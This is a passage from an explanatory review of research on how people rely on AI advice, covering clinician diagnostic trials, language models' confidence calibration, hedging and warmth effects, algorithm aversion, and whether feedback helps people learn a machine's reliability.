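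| | No advice | Right advice | Wrong advice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students | 68.2% | 72.7% | 57.6% |
| Human resources employees | 68.2% | 71.4% | 55.9% |

The two groups did equally well without advice and responded to it in nearly the same way. Wrong advice lowered the employees' scores by about 12 points, while right advice raised them by only 3. At those rates, the break-even formula predicts that advice would lower their overall score if it was wrong more than about 21% of the time, and it was wrong 25% of the time. Following all the advice would have given a score of 75%, but both groups stayed within a point of their unaided score.

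The employees had experience but were no better at this task than the students, perhaps because it mainly involved checking CVs against a list. The very experienced radiologists may have resisted wrong suggestions because they could see what was wrong with them, which takes skill at the task and not just years in the profession.

### Clinicians with chatbots

Recent trials have given clinicians advice from chatbots. In *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*, Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 101 American radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases alone or with one of three kinds of advice from GPT-4, an OpenAI model released in 2023. The researchers did not correct the model's errors. The table shows how often the radiologists' diagnoses matched the model's, with ranges that cover cases where its explanation was right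 and cases where it was wrong.

| Form of the advice | Model's accuracy | Matched a right diagnosis | Matched a wrong diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis | 75% | 81–90% | 25–31% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | 91–94% | 30% |
| Five ranked diagnoses (counting the first) | 65% | 75–88% | 63–80% |

The radiologists seem to have told good advice from bad quite well when the advice was a single diagnosis, with or without the reasoning behind it. They matched wrong advice far less often than the people who opened the chat in Shaw and Nave's puzzle experiments, though the tasks were too different for a close comparison.

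The step-by-step version raised accuracy by 12 points over working alone. The other two versions raised it by 5 and 2.5 points, but those gains could be due to chance. Radiologists with more and less experience benefited similarly. Specialists gained 13 points from the step-by-step version on cases in their own field, so their expertise didn't make the advice redundant.

Yet the model alone was more accurate than every group of radiologists. Radiologists in the step-by-step group lost some accuracy by rejecting the model's correct diagnoses. They also rejected most of its wrong ones, but that helped only when they then found the right diagnosis. By a rough calculation, they did so in at most about a third of the cases where the model was wrong, because otherwise they would have been more accurate than the model.

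Planted errors in AI advice clearly harmed doctors' diagnostic reasoning in a 2025 trial in Pakistan, reported in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. All 44 doctors had completed 20 hours of training in using AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT-4o's recommendations. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put errors into three of the six recommendations. About 70% of participants in both groups chose to consult ChatGPT, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

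| | Unaltered advice | Errors in three of six cases |
|---|---|---|
| Score for diagnostic reasoning | 84.9% | 73.3% |
| Right first-choice diagnosis | 90.5% | 76.1% |

After statistical adjustment, the accuracy of first-choice diagnoses differed by 18 points between the two groups, averaged over all six cases. Only three of the cases had planted errors. If the groups did equally well on the three without errors, the doctors with flawed advice did about 37 points worse on the three with them. Their 20 hours of training wasn't enough to protect them, but the trial had no group without AI, so it can't show whether flawed advice left doctors worse off than no advice.

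An earlier trial points towards too little reliance. Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, gave some doctors access to a chatbot and others only conventional resources. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* reports that, of the 50 doctors, those with the chatbot scored 76% and those without it scored 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The chatbot alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it. Some of the shortfall may come from what the doctors asked the chatbot, since those with access to it didn't necessarily see its diagnosis.

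The pattern is common in medicine. Medical Economics describes a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which doctors working with AI did no better than the AI alone. But most of these comparisons use average scores on prepared cases, where doctors have little chance to add information the AI lacks. The clinical histories in the X-ray experiment suggest that such information is useful.

### Skill and belief in one's skill

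People can't observe their own accuracy directly, so they have to weigh advice against how accurate they believe they are. Someone who is right 60% of the time but feels 80% sure will reject a machine that is right 75% of the time, even though following it would make them right more often.

He, Kuiper and Gadiraju (2023), in *Knowing About Knowing*, found this kind of under-reliance in an experiment where 249 people answered logic questions with help from an AI system. People who overestimated their own performance relied on the AI less than the others did. A tutorial that showed people their mistakes and explained the right answers helped them judge their own performance more accurately. Afterwards, those who had overrated themselves relied on the AI more appropriately, but those who had underrated themselves relied on it less appropriately and performed worse. The researchers suggest that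 learning how good they were may have led this second group to feel superior to the AI.

People who underrated themselves had done better before the tutorial because doubting their own ability led them to use the machine's good advice. People who judge their own ability accurately can still decide badly if they underestimate the machine, and correcting only one of these two beliefs can make their decisions worse.

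The X-ray data can be used to test whether experts' skill and confidence predict how much they gain from machine advice. Agarwal and colleagues note that a 2024 analysis found that neither experience nor unaided accuracy reliably predicted a radiologist's gain. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, re-examined this using all 227 radiologists and added their calibration, measured as the gap between their average confidence and their accuracy.

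Chance can distort such comparisons, because a radiologist who happens to read a few cases badly without the machine will look both unskilled and much improved by the advice. Martin therefore measured each radiologist's skill and calibration on patients other than the one used to measure the unaided starting point.

On his measure, which covers 15 kinds of finding, advice raised average accuracy by only 0.52 percentage points, from 90.1% to 90.6%. Radiologists who were one standard deviation less accurate gained 0.69 points more than equally well-calibrated colleagues, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more than equally accurate colleagues. These differences are about as large as the average gain, though the link with calibration was no longer statistically significant in several alternative versions of the analysis.

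The result makes sense if people who know how good they are are better at judging when to defer. But Martin's measure compares averages, so a radiologist could score well on it without knowing which of their readings were likely to be wrong. We also can't conclude from it that improving someone's calibration would help them use advice.

Using AI may make it harder for people to judge their own ability. *Beyond the Steeper Curve* (Koch, 2026) describes experiments by Fernandes and colleagues (2026) in which people worked on LSAT-style problems. In the first, people who used a language model scored about 3 points above the usual level but overestimated their scores by about 4 points. Low scorers usually overrate themselves more than high scorers do, but this difference shrank or disappeared when people used AI. Professionals who always work with a machine may likewise lose track of how well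 they would do alone, which they need to know to weigh its advice.

Advice can also change people's confidence when they reject it. *Study links conflicting AI advice to lower confidence in decisions* (Salvador, 2026) describes an experiment by Leily Soleimanof and Derrick Neufeld with 440 people. Each participant chatted briefly with a partner, predicted how much money the partner had given them, and rated their confidence. They then saw a conflicting estimate, supposedly from an AI, and answered again. Confidence fell after the advice, especially among people who rejected it.

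Losing confidence without changing your answer can be reasonable. Under the odds rule, a disagreement should make a person less sure even when it isn't strong enough to make them switch. The personnel experiments suggest that this doubt can be informative. In the student version, people who rejected correct advice were less confident in their decisions than people who had seen no advice, so some may have sensed that they were making a mistake.

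In the experiment with 440 people, those whose confidence matched their accuracy seem to have used their confidence to decide whether to follow the advice. Among them, 48% of those with low confidence moved towards the advice, compared with 14% of those with high confidence. The difference was smaller among people whose confidence was a poor guide to their accuracy. However, the researchers scripted the advice to fall above or below each person's first answer, so it contained no information about the partner, and the experiment can't show whether people were right to move towards it. The experiment also had no group without advice, so some of the fall in confidence may have come from answering twice.

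## Do people read a machine's stated confidence correctly?

A machine's average accuracy is a poor guide to whether any single answer is right, because its confidence can range from near certainty on one answer to little more than a guess on the next. Language models have some information about which of their answers are right, but users never see much of it.

The probability that a model assigns to its answer, the confidence that its words convey and the confidence that a reader takes from them can all differ. *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) illustrates this with a multiple-choice question. The model gives option C a probability of 46%, but someone who reads its explanation of why the answer is C thinks C is 95% likely to be right.

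### The gap between model and reader

Steyvers and colleagues measured the gap with 301 people and three models that are now several generations old. OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM 2 answered multiple-choice exam questions, and OpenAI's GPT-4o mini answered trivia questions.

Before a language model writes a word, it computes a probability for each word that could come next. For the exam questions, the researchers took the probabilities of the letters A, B, C and D and scaled them to add up to 100%. The trivia questions had no fixed options, so the researchers showed GPT-4o its own answer, asked whether it was true or false, and used the probability it gave to "true". Participants did not see these probabilities. Each read 40 questions with the model's answers and explanations, and estimated the chance that each answer was right.

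The researchers measured calibration error and discrimination for both the model's confidence and the readers'. To calculate calibration error, they grouped answers by confidence and averaged the gap between each group's confidence and its share of correct answers, so a perfect score is 0. Discrimination is the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer gets more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect score is 1.

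| | Model's own confidence | Readers, default wording | Readers, matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.10 | 0.26 | 0.15 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.15 | 0.29 | 0.23 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.14 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.69 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.65 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.78 | 0.59 | 0.69 |

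With the models' default explanations, readers could barely tell right answers from wrong ones, and people who thought they knew a topic well were not clearly better at it. Readers also overestimated the models' accuracy, though the choice of questions may explain part of this. The researchers picked questions that covered all levels of model confidence about evenly, so many were hard for the models. GPT-4o got 63% of its set right, compared with 85% of a larger sample, so a reader who expected its usual accuracy would look overconfident. Discrimination, the ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, doesn't depend on how many answers are right, so the discrimination gap is the stronger finding.

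In a second set of experiments, the models began their explanations with "I am not sure", "I am somewhat sure" or "I am sure", and readers adjusted their confidence in the right direction. Readers were also more confident when the explanation was longer. The long explanations had a median of 64 to 115 words, depending on the model, and the short ones 24 to 34. The shortest had about nine words and gave no reasons. The extra words didn't help readers spot errors, as discrimination was 0.54 with the long explanations and 0.57 with the nine-word statements.

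Each question appeared with all three phrases, whatever the model's real confidence. To see what would happen if the phrases matched that confidence, Steyvers and colleagues kept only the ratings where the phrase matched. For GPT-3.5, for example, they kept "I am not sure" when the model's confidence was at most 65% and "I am sure" when it was above 75%. This narrowed the discrimination gap by about two thirds for GPT-3.5, half for GPT-4o and a third for PaLM 2.

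Nobody used such a system live, and the researchers chose the cut-off points that gave the best scores on the same data, which inflates the result. But some of the benefit remains when the results are averaged over all the cut-offs they tried, with discrimination for GPT-3.5 at 0.65, compared with 0.59 for the default wording.

### What people assume when the machine gives no confidence

AI models rarely express doubt unprompted. *Referential Uncertainty in Human-AI Collaboration* (Poelitz, Doshi-Velez and Lindley, 2026) studied a puzzle task in which a person describes a piece and an AI system has to find and place it. The study tested OpenAI's GPT-4.1, GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. GPT-4.1 picked the wrong piece almost half the time but asked for clarification on only 3.5% of instructions. Even GPT-5, which asked most often, did so on only 16.7%. Each model hedged on fewer than 1%.

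Users therefore usually have to guess how sure a machine is. *Beliefs about accuracy shape confidence attributions to humans and artificial agents* (Colombatto and Fleming, 2026) reports seven experiments on how they do this. In most of them, participants watched a person and a machine make a series of choices and rated how confident each seemed from 0 to 100. The same program generated both sets of choices or drew them from the same records, so the two were equally accurate and fast.

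| Task | Person | Machine |
|---|---|---|
| Finding a faint pattern (robot, human-like speed) | 46 | 54 |
| Finding a faint pattern (robot, faster) | 52 | 64 |
| Finding a faint pattern ("computer algorithm") | 48 | 57 |
| Judging which country has more people | 59 | 63 |
| Naming the emotion on a face | 70 | 70 |

People assumed that the machine was more confident than a person on every task except reading emotions, probably because they expected machines to be better at the other tasks. To test this, Colombatto and Fleming showed participants two algorithms, one that was right 79% of the time and another that was right 54%. They then made the two equally accurate. Participants still rated the first as more confident, but only by 59 to 55, so beliefs about accuracy seem to explain some of the effect, though perhaps not all.

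Participants also took fast answers as a sign of confidence. People tend to hesitate when they are unsure, but a chatbot's speed depends largely on its hardware and the length of its answer, so speed is a much worse guide to a chatbot's confidence than to a person's.

In the advice-taking experiment, 52 people looked for the faint pattern, saw an adviser's choice and could then change their own. When they disagreed with the adviser, they changed their answer more often if the adviser was an algorithm than if it was a person, although both were equally accurate. This fits the idea that people defer to machines because they assume machines are confident, but the experiment can't confirm that because participants didn't rate the advisers' confidence on each choice. Colombatto and Fleming registered their plans for this experiment and the four before it between December 2022 and April 2023, just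 after ChatGPT came out. People who have since seen chatbots make confident mistakes may assume something different.

People also judge for themselves which questions are hard for a machine. In Yazan, Situmeang and Verberne (2026), *The Decision to Verify*, 199 people answered six factual questions with help from a GPT-4.1 chatbot that answered three of them correctly. People agreed with the chatbot much less when they thought a question was hard for it. But this difference was about as large when the chatbot was right as when it was wrong, so their judgments did little to help them tell right answers from wrong ones. People rated the difficulty after answering, so some may have called a question hard for the chatbot because they had already rejected its answer.

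### Are numbers better than words?

A percentage seems more precise than a phrase like "somewhat sure", and people respond to percentages. Poelitz and colleagues report that Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) found users accepted recommendations more often when their confidence scores were high. Rechkemmer and Yin (2022) found that stated confidence changed people's beliefs about whether a model was right, but the accuracy they observed had a stronger effect on whether they accepted its answers.

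But the percentage itself may be badly wrong. In the puzzle task, GPT-4.1's next-word probabilities implied an average confidence of 97% in its choices, but only 53% were right. Poelitz and colleagues tried two remedies, rescaling the probabilities and asking the model separately how likely each piece was to be the right one.

| Source of the confidence figure | Average confidence | Calibration error | Discrimination |
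|---|---|---|---|
| Next-word probabilities | 97% | 0.44 | 0.64 |
| The same, rescaled | 53% | 0.16 | 0.62 |
| Asking the model | 55% | 0.15 | 0.65 |

Both remedies largely brought the model's average stated confidence in line with its accuracy, but neither made that confidence much better at separating right choices from wrong ones. A user would learn that the model is wrong about half of the time, but not which choices are likely to be wrong.

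The uncertainty the model reported when asked also gave little warning of added errors. When the researchers added pieces that looked like the right one, errors rose from 19% to 50%, but the reported uncertainty barely changed. The model often moved most of its probability to the wrong piece instead of dividing it among the similar ones.

Confidence scores are also hard to compare across systems. The trivia experts in *AI, Take the Wheel* saw answers from two AI systems, each with a confidence score. On a question about the periodic table, one system gave the wrong answer, carbon, with 93% confidence, and the other gave the right one, nitrogen, with 87%. The 16 systems in the tournament came from different builders, and their accuracy ranged from 30% to 80%, so the same 90% score could reflect very different chances of being right.

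The teams mostly ignored the scores, citing them in only 2.2% of the decisions they made with AI help. When they followed the scores, they were right 52.3% of the time, so ignoring them was probably sensible. In another part of the game, one system interrupted a question to answer "Willy Wonka" with 90% confidence. The right answer was Christ, and the team immediately asked to mute the system for the rest of the game.

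### One hedge for every answer

Adding a phrase such as "I'm not sure, but" to an answer makes people less likely to accept it. Whether that improves their decisions depends on which answers include the phrase.

In a hypothetical example, a chatbot answers 100 questions and gets 60 right. Its user normally accepts 90% of its answers, whether they are right or wrong. When she rejects one, she gives her own answer, which is right half the time. When the chatbot hedges, she accepts 50% of its answers.

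| | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Final answers that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No hedges | 54 of 60 | 36 of 40 | 59 |
| The same hedge on every answer | 30 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 55 |
| Hedges on wrong answers only | 54 of 60 | 20 of 40 | 67 |

With the same hedge on every answer, she accepts 16 fewer wrong answers, which would probably count as a success in a study of over-reliance. But she also rejects 24 more right ones, and her score falls because each extra rejection swaps an answer with a 60% chance of being right for one with a 50% chance. Hedging every answer would help only if her own answers were better than the chatbot's.

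Poelitz and colleagues tested something similar with 210 people, who read recorded exchanges from the puzzle task and said whether they would accept the AI's latest move. Only 36% of the moves were right, and most participants couldn't see the AI's board. Some saw the AI's original message, and others saw the message with an exact description of the piece added. Two further groups saw the description with hedges on some moves. For one group, the researchers used the correct answers to hedge about half of the wrong moves and none of the right ones. For the other, they hedged the moves where the model's stated uncertainty was high.

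| Message | Right moves accepted | Wrong moves accepted | Right decisions (rough calculation) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 79% | 78% | 43% |
| With description | 79% | 57% | 56% |
| With description and hedges on wrong moves | 74% | 36% | 67% |
| With description and hedges from the model's uncertainty | 60% | 50% | 54% |

One group saw hedges placed using the correct answers, and another saw hedges placed using the model's own uncertainty. Both groups thought the AI sounded about equally unsure, but only the hedges based on the correct answers clearly improved decisions. Of the moves hedged because the model was uncertain, 69% were wrong, compared with 64% of all moves, so its uncertainty barely helped identify the wrong ones. When these hedges fell on correct moves, acceptance of those moves dropped from 87% to 49%.

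The difference between the last row and the description alone could be due to chance, so the experiment doesn't prove that badly placed hedges do harm. Participants also said only what they would do, and might have checked more carefully in a live game. But the result is close to what the hypothetical example predicts for hedges that are barely related to errors.

An earlier study seems more favourable to hedging. Kim and colleagues (2024) tested first-person doubt ("I'm not sure, but...") in an AI system's answers to medical questions. Wu, Jobanputra and colleagues (2025) report in *How AI Responses Shape User Beliefs* that this doubt helped reduce reliance on wrong answers. However, Yazan and colleagues note that people with access to the AI in Kim's experiment did worse overall than people without it. If so, anything that made people rely on the AI less could have helped, even a hedge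 unrelated to which answers were wrong.

### Tone, detail and warmth

Hedging has a drawback when the advice is right. Wu and colleagues asked 304 people to rate how much they believed factual claims or agreed with opinions, on a scale from 0 to 100, before and after reading an AI response. The AI was always right about the factual claims, and its tone was hedged ("I'm not sure"), plain, or emphatic ("Undoubtedly").

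| Tone | Average move towards the AI's position | Responses after which people moved away from it |
|---|---|---|
| Hedged | 10.6 points | 553 |
| Plain | 15.6 points | 429 |
| Emphatic | 13.2 points | 425 |

Plain, emphatic and hedged wording each appeared about 2,400 times. Plain wording was the most persuasive, and emphatic wording was not clearly better than hedged wording at getting people to change sides. Wu and colleagues found no hedges in their model's default answers, so the default was already close to the most persuasive tone. The hedged responses mixed first-person doubt with impersonal phrases such as "It is not clear", so the experiment can't show whether phrasing doubt in the first person makes a difference.

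People also changed sides more often when a response contained at least two sources, facts and statistics instead of only one source and one fact. This resembles the effect of length in the experiments by Steyvers and colleagues, but being swayed by extra evidence may be more reasonable, because it can be a good reason to believe something. The AI never got the facts wrong, so the study can't show whether detail or an emphatic tone makes people accept more errors.

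A chatbot's warmth may affect whether people agree with it, even though warmth has nothing to do with whether an answer is right. Yazan and colleagues gave some participants a neutral chatbot and others a warm one, which gave the same answers with emojis, emotional language and an opening "Amazing question!". Participants could also search the web. Those with the warm chatbot agreed with wrong answers more often (p = 0.030).

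Yazan and colleagues conclude that warmth increases over-reliance, but it may make people agree more with the chatbot whether it is right or wrong. The estimated effect was almost as large for right answers (0.66, in the units of their model) as for wrong ones (0.72), though the effect for right answers narrowly missed statistical significance. Across all six questions, warmth had no clear effect on agreement or accuracy. If warmth does make people agree more, it has the opposite effect to hedging every answer, and would help people whose chatbot is more accurate than they are and hurt everyone else.

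### When accurate confidence can't help

Even perfectly calibrated confidence from a machine may not improve a person's choices. A low confidence figure gives the person reason to prefer their own answer only if it is below their own chance of being right on that question.

Suppose a machine sorts questions into three equal groups and correctly states its chance of being right for each group. Carla and David each get half of the questions right on their own. Carla does equally well on all three groups, but David does worse on the groups where the machine is also more likely to be wrong.

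| Machine's chance of being right | Carla's chance | David's chance |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 50% | 80% |
| 60% | 50% | 50% |
| 30% | 50% | 20% |

Carla and David would each score 60% if they always followed the machine. With the confidence figures, Carla can answer the last group herself and score about 67%. David can't improve on 60%, because the machine is more likely to be right than he is on every group, even the last, where its 30% confidence correctly indicates that it is probably wrong.

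In a study by Steyvers and colleagues, people answering exam questions with a model's help gave the model's answer 82% of the time. When they chose a different answer, they were right 33% of the time, while the model was right on 39% of those questions. Wording that matched the model's confidence made people better at judging which of its answers were right, but their own answers became no more accurate. In a 2020 study by Zhang and colleagues, confidence scores didn't improve decisions either, because people struggled with the same cases in which the AI had low confidence.

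The figure would still be useful to David if he had options besides his own answer and the machine's. He could look up the answer, ask someone who knows the subject, or say "I don't know", as people could in Marcoccia and colleagues' film quiz.

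## Do people learn how reliable a machine is?

Someone who uses the same machine every day can judge how good it is by following its advice and seeing what happens, instead of guessing from its tone or label. This works only if they find out when the advice was wrong and adjust their trust sensibly.

### After an algorithm makes a mistake

An influential early answer was that people respond too harshly to a machine's mistakes. *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015) reports five experiments with 2,367 people. In the first, participants played business school admissions officers and predicted the percentile at which real students had finished in their class. A statistical model made the same predictions from the same data. Some participants began with 15 practice cases, in which they saw the right answer next to the model's forecast, their own forecast or both. Others had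 no practice. Everyone then chose whether their own forecasts or the model's would determine their bonus on ten new cases.

People who had seen the model's forecasts chose it less often than people who hadn't, although it was more accurate than the participants in every experiment. Participants' errors were 15% to 29% larger than the model's when they made forecasts about business students, and nearly twice as large when they ranked American states by air passengers. Of those who saw both the human and the model forecasts, 83% saw the model do better. Even that 83% chose the model less often than people who had never seen it perform, though in one experiment the difference could be due to chance. Seeing their own errors didn't make people less likely to choose their own forecasts. The effect also appeared when the alternative was another participant's forecasts, so people's pride in their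 own forecasts can't fully explain it.

Dietvorst and colleagues conclude that people lose confidence in an algorithm faster than in a human who makes the same mistake, but the estimates participants gave in the first experiment complicate this conclusion. The table shows how often participants thought each forecaster came within five percentiles of the truth.

| | Saw neither | Saw the model only | Saw both | Actual rate |
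|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model | 47% | 28% | 37% | 18% |
| Participant | 37% | 33% | 32% | 14% |

People with no practice expected far too much of the model, and seeing its errors brought estimates closer to the truth. Those who had seen both forecasters put the model 5 points ahead of themselves, very near its real lead of 4. Yet across the experiments, most people who had seen the model perform bet on the human. In the larger of the two airline experiments, people who had seen both forecasters overestimated the model's average error, putting it at 6.5 ranks when it was about 4.4. People gave all of these estimates after choosing which forecaster to bet on, so some may have been justifying their choice.

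Participants also had to choose one forecast or the other and couldn't blend them, so the experiments can't show how much weight people would have given the model as an adviser. *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2016) found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. A 2024 replication with the same main title, *Overcoming algorithm aversion*, confirmed this only in part and had problems reproducing the earlier results.

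### An assistant that is always wrong

With chatbots, people often make the opposite mistake. *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026), by Jones, Wong and colleagues, describes four experiments in which participants answered 30 tricky two-option questions about physics, probability, logic and facts, then discussed five of them with an adviser. Participants got only about half of the 30 questions right.

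In the first three experiments, the adviser was GPT-4.5, an OpenAI model, instructed to argue for whichever answer the researchers assigned it. It was right in all, half or none of the first four conversations. It agreed with the participant's first answer in two of these conversations and disagreed in the other two. In the fifth, it always disagreed.

The 123 students in the first experiment learned the right answer after each conversation, but the 128 in the second did not. In both experiments, the fifth question was one the student felt unsure about, and the assistant argued for the right answer about half the time, regardless of its record. The last two columns show how often students ended up with the assistant's answer.

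| Record over four conversations | Estimated chance of being right next | With feedback | Without feedback |
|---|---|---|---|
| All right | 83% | 95% | 90% |
| Half right | 50% | 80% | 88% |
| All wrong | 17% | 61% | 89% |

The second column is a rough benchmark, not a result. Someone who starts with no idea how accurate an adviser is, and then sees it get s answers right out of n, should estimate

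chance of being right next time = (s + 1) / (n + 2)

In the first experiment, students' initial answers to the fifth question were right 51% of the time. By the rule for two-option questions, they should always have followed the assistant with the perfect record and never the one that had been wrong four times. Feedback moved them toward this, but they still fell well short. Three in five took the answer of an assistant they had just seen give four wrong answers in a row.

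A student could defend this by citing her experience with chatbots outside the laboratory. If they had given her 18 right answers out of 20, the same formula would still give this one an estimated accuracy of 73% after four failures. But a chatbot that is right 90% of the time would get four answers in a row wrong only once in 10,000 tries, so she should have suspected that this one was different from the others.

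Without feedback, students couldn't see how often each assistant had been right, so treating the three alike wasn't a failure of reasoning. It is more surprising that they noticed so little in four conversations full of false arguments. They did rate the assistant that had always been right as making fewer errors than the other two (3.0 against 4.0 on a scale from 1 to 7), but they followed all three equally. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) distinguishes this failure, in which beliefs change but reliance doesn't, from cases where feedback leaves beliefs unchanged or changes them too little.

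### When a good record misleads

The first two experiments took place at different times, so the third randomly assigned 420 students to feedback or no feedback. It also made persuasion harder by using, as the fifth question, the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average). The assistant always argued for the wrong answer to this question. Half of the groups saw only a one-line hint naming the assistant's answer instead of having a conversation. The table shows how often students gave up their correct answer.

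| | Assistant right four times | Assistant wrong four times |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, no feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, no feedback | 19% | 16% |

Students without feedback showed no clear response to the assistant's record, since the gap between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Students with feedback responded strongly to the record. Feedback made them less likely to give up a right answer when the assistant was bad, but more likely to do so when a good assistant made its first mistake. Averaged over the two kinds of assistant, students gave up a right answer in a little over 40% of conversations with or without feedback.

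The 67% who switched were responding sensibly to the evidence. Across the experiments, 45% of answers given with at least 90% confidence were wrong. Feedback had also just shown these students that they were wrong on two of four questions they had felt sure about, while the assistant was right on all four. They lost because the experiment was designed so that a reliable adviser would fail on the next question, and people can't predict from an adviser's past record when it will fail.

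*Learning to Trust* (2026) suggests that people can learn which of a machine's answers to trust, as well as how often to trust them, if the machine shows a confidence figure and they have enough practice. In each of 50 trials, participants judged whether an AI system was right. Their accuracy rose from 62% in the first ten trials to 86% in the last ten when the system's confidence was a fair guide, and from 55% to 87% when the system was overconfident. Even when high confidence meant that an answer was more likely to be wrong, accuracy rose from 42% to 69%. By the end, these participants had partly learned to treat high confidence as a sign of error.

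Jones and colleagues also found that people could sometimes recognise a false argument without feedback. In the third experiment's earlier conversations, an assistant that disagreed with the student persuaded them 81% of the time when it was right and 48% when it was wrong. Bare hints had no such advantage when they were right, so the advantage seems to have come from the discussion. It also depended on prior knowledge. Pooling the experiments, Jones and colleagues estimate that right answers were about 17 points more persuasive than wrong ones for people who were 90% sure of their first answer, and about 1 point more for people who were 50% sure.

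Students who resisted the assistant's false claims did not trust it less afterward. Jones and colleagues suggest that these students were confident enough to keep their own answers but not to conclude that the assistant was unreliable.

### Human advisers

The track record affected how people responded to hints as well as conversations, and on the main measure the effect wasn't clearly smaller for hints. Feedback may therefore work simply because people treat the record as evidence of how good a signal is, without building up personal trust in the assistant. Conversation also makes advice more persuasive, whether the record is good or bad.

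If that were the full explanation, a human adviser with the same record should benefit just as much. The fourth experiment tested this with 263 decision-makers, each advised by either GPT-5 or another participant. All the decision-makers got feedback, and their adviser had been right in either all or half of the first four conversations. In the fifth, the adviser disagreed with them and was right about half of the time.

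| | Followed after a perfect record | Followed after a half-right record |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot | 90% | 55% |
| Human | 51% | 45% |

Over all five conversations, people ended up with the chatbot's answer 83% of the time and the human adviser's 65% of the time. Only the chatbot clearly benefited from having a perfect record rather than a half-right one. The human advisers may have weakened the effect of their record by arguing badly. They had to defend an assigned answer that they often didn't believe, their messages were about a quarter as long as the chatbot's, and they made false statements in 35% of the conversations in which they were arguing for the correct answer.

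These results fit part of what Dietvorst and colleagues found. In the group whose adviser was right half the time, people who disagreed with the chatbot followed it 74% of the time in the first conversation and 55% in the last, while the figures for human advisers barely changed (50% and 45%). So errors seem to have reduced people's reliance on the chatbot more. But they relied on it so much more at first that, even after the drop, they followed it at least as often as they followed a person. The comparison is imperfect because nobody told participants whether their adviser was a person or a chatbot. Nearly all of those with the chatbot recognised it, but about half of those with a human adviser thought that it was an AI.

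In all four experiments, people's trust in the chatbot started high, so a good record could raise it only a little. Bad results could lower it, but only if people saw them. Participants were not paid for accuracy and had all five conversations in one session, so people with more at stake or months of use might learn better.

### Why agreement is a poor substitute for feedback

People who can't check a machine's answers can still notice how often it agrees with them. Jones and colleagues review earlier research on human advisers, which found that people use this cue and that it can help them judge how reliable an adviser is. If your own answers are mostly right, an adviser who often agrees with you is probably reliable too.

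The cue fails when the person and the machine make the same mistakes. Suppose Emma gets 70 of 100 two-option questions right and tries three machines without seeing the correct answers.

| Machine | Right answers | Agrees with Emma | Questions on which at least one of them is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: mistakes unrelated to hers | 80 | 62 | 94 |
| B: shares some of her mistakes | 80 | 80 | 85 |
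| C: makes all of her mistakes and ten more | 60 | 90 | 70 |

If Emma judged by agreement, she would pick C, which is less accurate than she is and never right when she is wrong. She would like A least, although it could help her most. When she and C give the same wrong answer, she gets no hint of a problem and probably feels surer. Grgić-Hlača, Castelluccia and Gummadi, in *Taking Advice from (Dis)Similar Machines*, note the appeal of designing algorithms that complement what people know. Without feedback, users may see such an algorithm's disagreement with them as a fault, although it is the algorithm's main strength.

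Agreement is also uninformative for someone who is only guessing. If Emma were right half of the time and her mistakes were unrelated to the machine's, any machine would agree with her on about half of the questions, however accurate it was. The students in the experiments by Jones and colleagues were close to guessing. The design also fixed agreement at two of the first four conversations, so the students couldn't learn anything from how often the machine agreed with them. People might therefore learn somewhat more without feedback when they know the subject well.

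### Does feedback help people and machines do better together?

People who learn how reliable a machine is should eventually get better results with it. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024), in *When combinations of humans and AI are useful*, pooled 370 effect sizes from 74 studies of people working with AI on tasks such as classifying images, predicting house prices and writing code. On average, the combination did worse than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI. It tended to do better than either alone when people were more accurate than the AI, and worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

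This standard is strict because a person can benefit a lot from a machine's advice and still be less accurate than the machine alone, like the shop manager who moved only 0.4 of the way towards the forecast of her more accurate program. People's usual tendency to discount advice could therefore help explain why combinations did worse than the AI alone when the AI was more accurate.

Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026) re-examined all 74 studies in *Fostering human learning is crucial for boosting human–AI synergy*, and argue that these studies gave people little chance to learn. The typical study had one session of about 30 trials, with no practice and no outcome feedback. Only ten studies gave people the right answers in at least some conditions, and only three of those examined how people's use of the AI changed over time. A separate review of 124 studies found feedback in just six.

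The table gives their estimates in Hedges' g, which is almost the same as Cohen's d. A positive number means the combination beat the better of the two.

| Studies | Effect sizes | Estimate | 95% range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Without feedback | 272 | −0.17 | −0.37 to 0.00 |
| With feedback | 98 | 0.12 | −0.28 to 0.34 |
| Explanations but no feedback | 148 | −0.31 | −0.48 to −0.11 |
| Explanations and feedback | 24 | 0.30 | −0.18 to 0.48 |

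Both estimates with feedback are positive, but their ranges include zero, so the data don't establish that people with feedback beat the better of the two. The evidence that feedback makes a difference is also weak. Berger and colleagues report a Bayes factor of 2.36, which means the data are 2.36 times as likely if feedback matters as if it doesn't. Someone who began at even odds should now be about 70% sure that it matters.

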